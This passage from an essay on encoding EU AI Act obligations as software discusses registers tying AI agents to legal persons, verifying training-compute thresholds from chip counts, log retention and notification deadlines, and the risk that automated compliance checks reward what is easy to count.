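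The rest is a proposal for shared libraries of verified legal rules, version-controlled like software, and for enforcement by limiting an AI system's electricity or computing power. The paper does not implement any enforcement, encode any provision of AI law or give a method for resolving conflicting duties.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues' Autonomy Under Law Architecture (November 2026) is the scheme mentioned at the start, in which a register ties each AI agent to a legal person. They have published two open-source protocols for it, LARC and AURA. The open questions they list include a formal specification, an analysis of possible attacks, a basis in legislation and empirical validation, so there is no evidence yet of how well the architecture works.

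The most ambitious part of the proposal is a "legal context clause", which would bring current legislation and court decisions into each check. Someone would have to encode those laws first, or the software would have to interpret them at run time. The design has deterministic clauses and others that need "semantic evaluation", which suggests it would do some of both. Semantic evaluation presumably means a model judges what the words mean, and it can make mistakes.

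The register also covers only the agents that companies enter in it. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations already have AI agents that nobody in charge approved, and these are the least likely to appear in the register.

Neither proposal encodes the AI Act, and no team appears to have published an encoding of the whole Act. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk offers a compliance checker, an online questionnaire that helps companies find out which duties may apply to them. It relies on a company's own answers and does not test whether the company has fulfilled its duties.

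A team that had encoded the Act in 2024 would already have much to revise. Besides setting new dates and exceptions, the 2026 amendments prohibited certain AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The permission to use sensitive personal data to detect bias, which used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, is now in a new article and also covers other providers and organisations that use AI systems.

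### Who supplies the facts

Even a perfect encoding of Article 51 would depend on a figure that the developer supplies. If a developer reports that it used 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model, the encoded rule returns no presumption. Anyone who re-runs the rule on that figure will get the same result, but this does not show whether the figure is accurate.

The Wolfram paper describes a similar pattern in tax. It attributes most illegal results from tax software to people manipulating how real events are recorded as accounting entries, not to calculation errors.

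Computing power is one of the easier facts to measure from outside. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, the chips would perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations, but real training is less efficient. At 40% of full speed, the total is 1.04 × 10^25, just above the 10^25 threshold. At 35%, it is 9.1 × 10^24, just below. The data centre's bill shows the number of chips and days but not how efficiently the chips ran, so it would justify an inspection but not prove that the developer crossed the threshold.

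Even at full speed, 3,000 chips would reach only 7.8 × 10^24, so the bill alone would show that this run stayed below the threshold. The bill would not reveal a second run at another data centre.

The Act gives authorities some means to obtain facts. Article 53 lets the Commission prescribe how developers calculate certain figures, including training compute, so that their documentation is "comparable and verifiable". If a developer fails to notify the Commission that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category, the Commission can place it there on its own initiative. The amending regulation also sets out the power of the Commission's AI Office to demand information and inspect premises when it supervises AI systems. Applying an encoded rule to figures from an inspection gives much better evidence than applying it to figures the company entered on a form.

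Logs have a similar weakness. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically but does not prohibit providers from editing the records afterwards. Providers must keep the logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and at least six months, whereas they must keep technical documents for ten years. An auditor who arrives in the third year may therefore find a complete description of the system but no record of what it did. Outsiders could then no longer verify an earlier finding by re-running it, unless someone had kept a copy of the facts.

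Logs don't help with events that the company never recorded or recognised as incidents. Authorities have to learn about these from others, such as hospitals, customers or employees. A company's public statements can't reliably replace this outside evidence. In the same lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its AI.

### Encodings as lists of required facts

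An encoding can still help before anyone has verified the facts, because it determines which facts a company has to disclose. Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will. To check whether a developer met this deadline, a program needs the dates when training passed the threshold, when the developer knew that it would, and when the developer notified the Commission.

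Suppose a developer approved a training plan on 1 March, passed the threshold on 20 June and notified the Commission on 1 July. The notification was due by 4 July if only the actual crossing counts, but by 15 March if approving the plan meant the developer knew it would pass the threshold. A written report could mention only the June date, and few readers would notice the omission. A form based on the encoding would have a field for each date, so a missing date would be visible.

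The form also makes the developer's statements easier to test. Auditors can check a date or a number of chips against a supplier's invoice, but not a promise to take safety seriously. A solver can show which facts could change the verdict, so auditors can focus on those. In the example with 3,000 chips, they could ignore how efficiently the chips ran and look for other training runs.

Regulators can use the same facts to apply several laws. If a developer discloses its training compute once, including fine-tuning, authorities in both Brussels and California can apply their compute thresholds. This does not require encoding the vague provisions, so it is already possible for a small part of AI law.

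### What is easy to count

The main objection is that encoding draws attention to the duties that are easiest to count. Software can confirm that a provider has kept its documents for the required ten years, but not that the documents describe a safe system. A company could pass every automated check and still ignore its product's most serious risk.

This could do harm in incident reporting. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one purpose of reporting is to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns. Suppose one company investigates every complaint and reports 12 incidents, one of them late, while another investigates nothing and reports none. An encoded deadline check would find one breach at the first company and none at the second. An authority that ranked companies by this check would rank the second higher, even though it gave no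 warning.

In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, Pearl and Jason Healey (2026) observe that cybersecurity compliance tasks can overwhelm companies "for little actual improvement in security or reduced risk". They expect AI to make much of this work cheaper. That is good for companies, but it also makes the paperwork less useful as evidence. If a language model can produce a complete risk management file in an afternoon, the file is no longer evidence that anyone thought about the risks.

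Paper checklists have the same fault, but automation could make it worse, because a check that takes almost no effort will tend to replace an inspection that takes weeks. An encoding can limit this by including the provisions that it cannot decide. Article 9 would then be marked "undecided" until a named person entered a judgement and the reasons for it.
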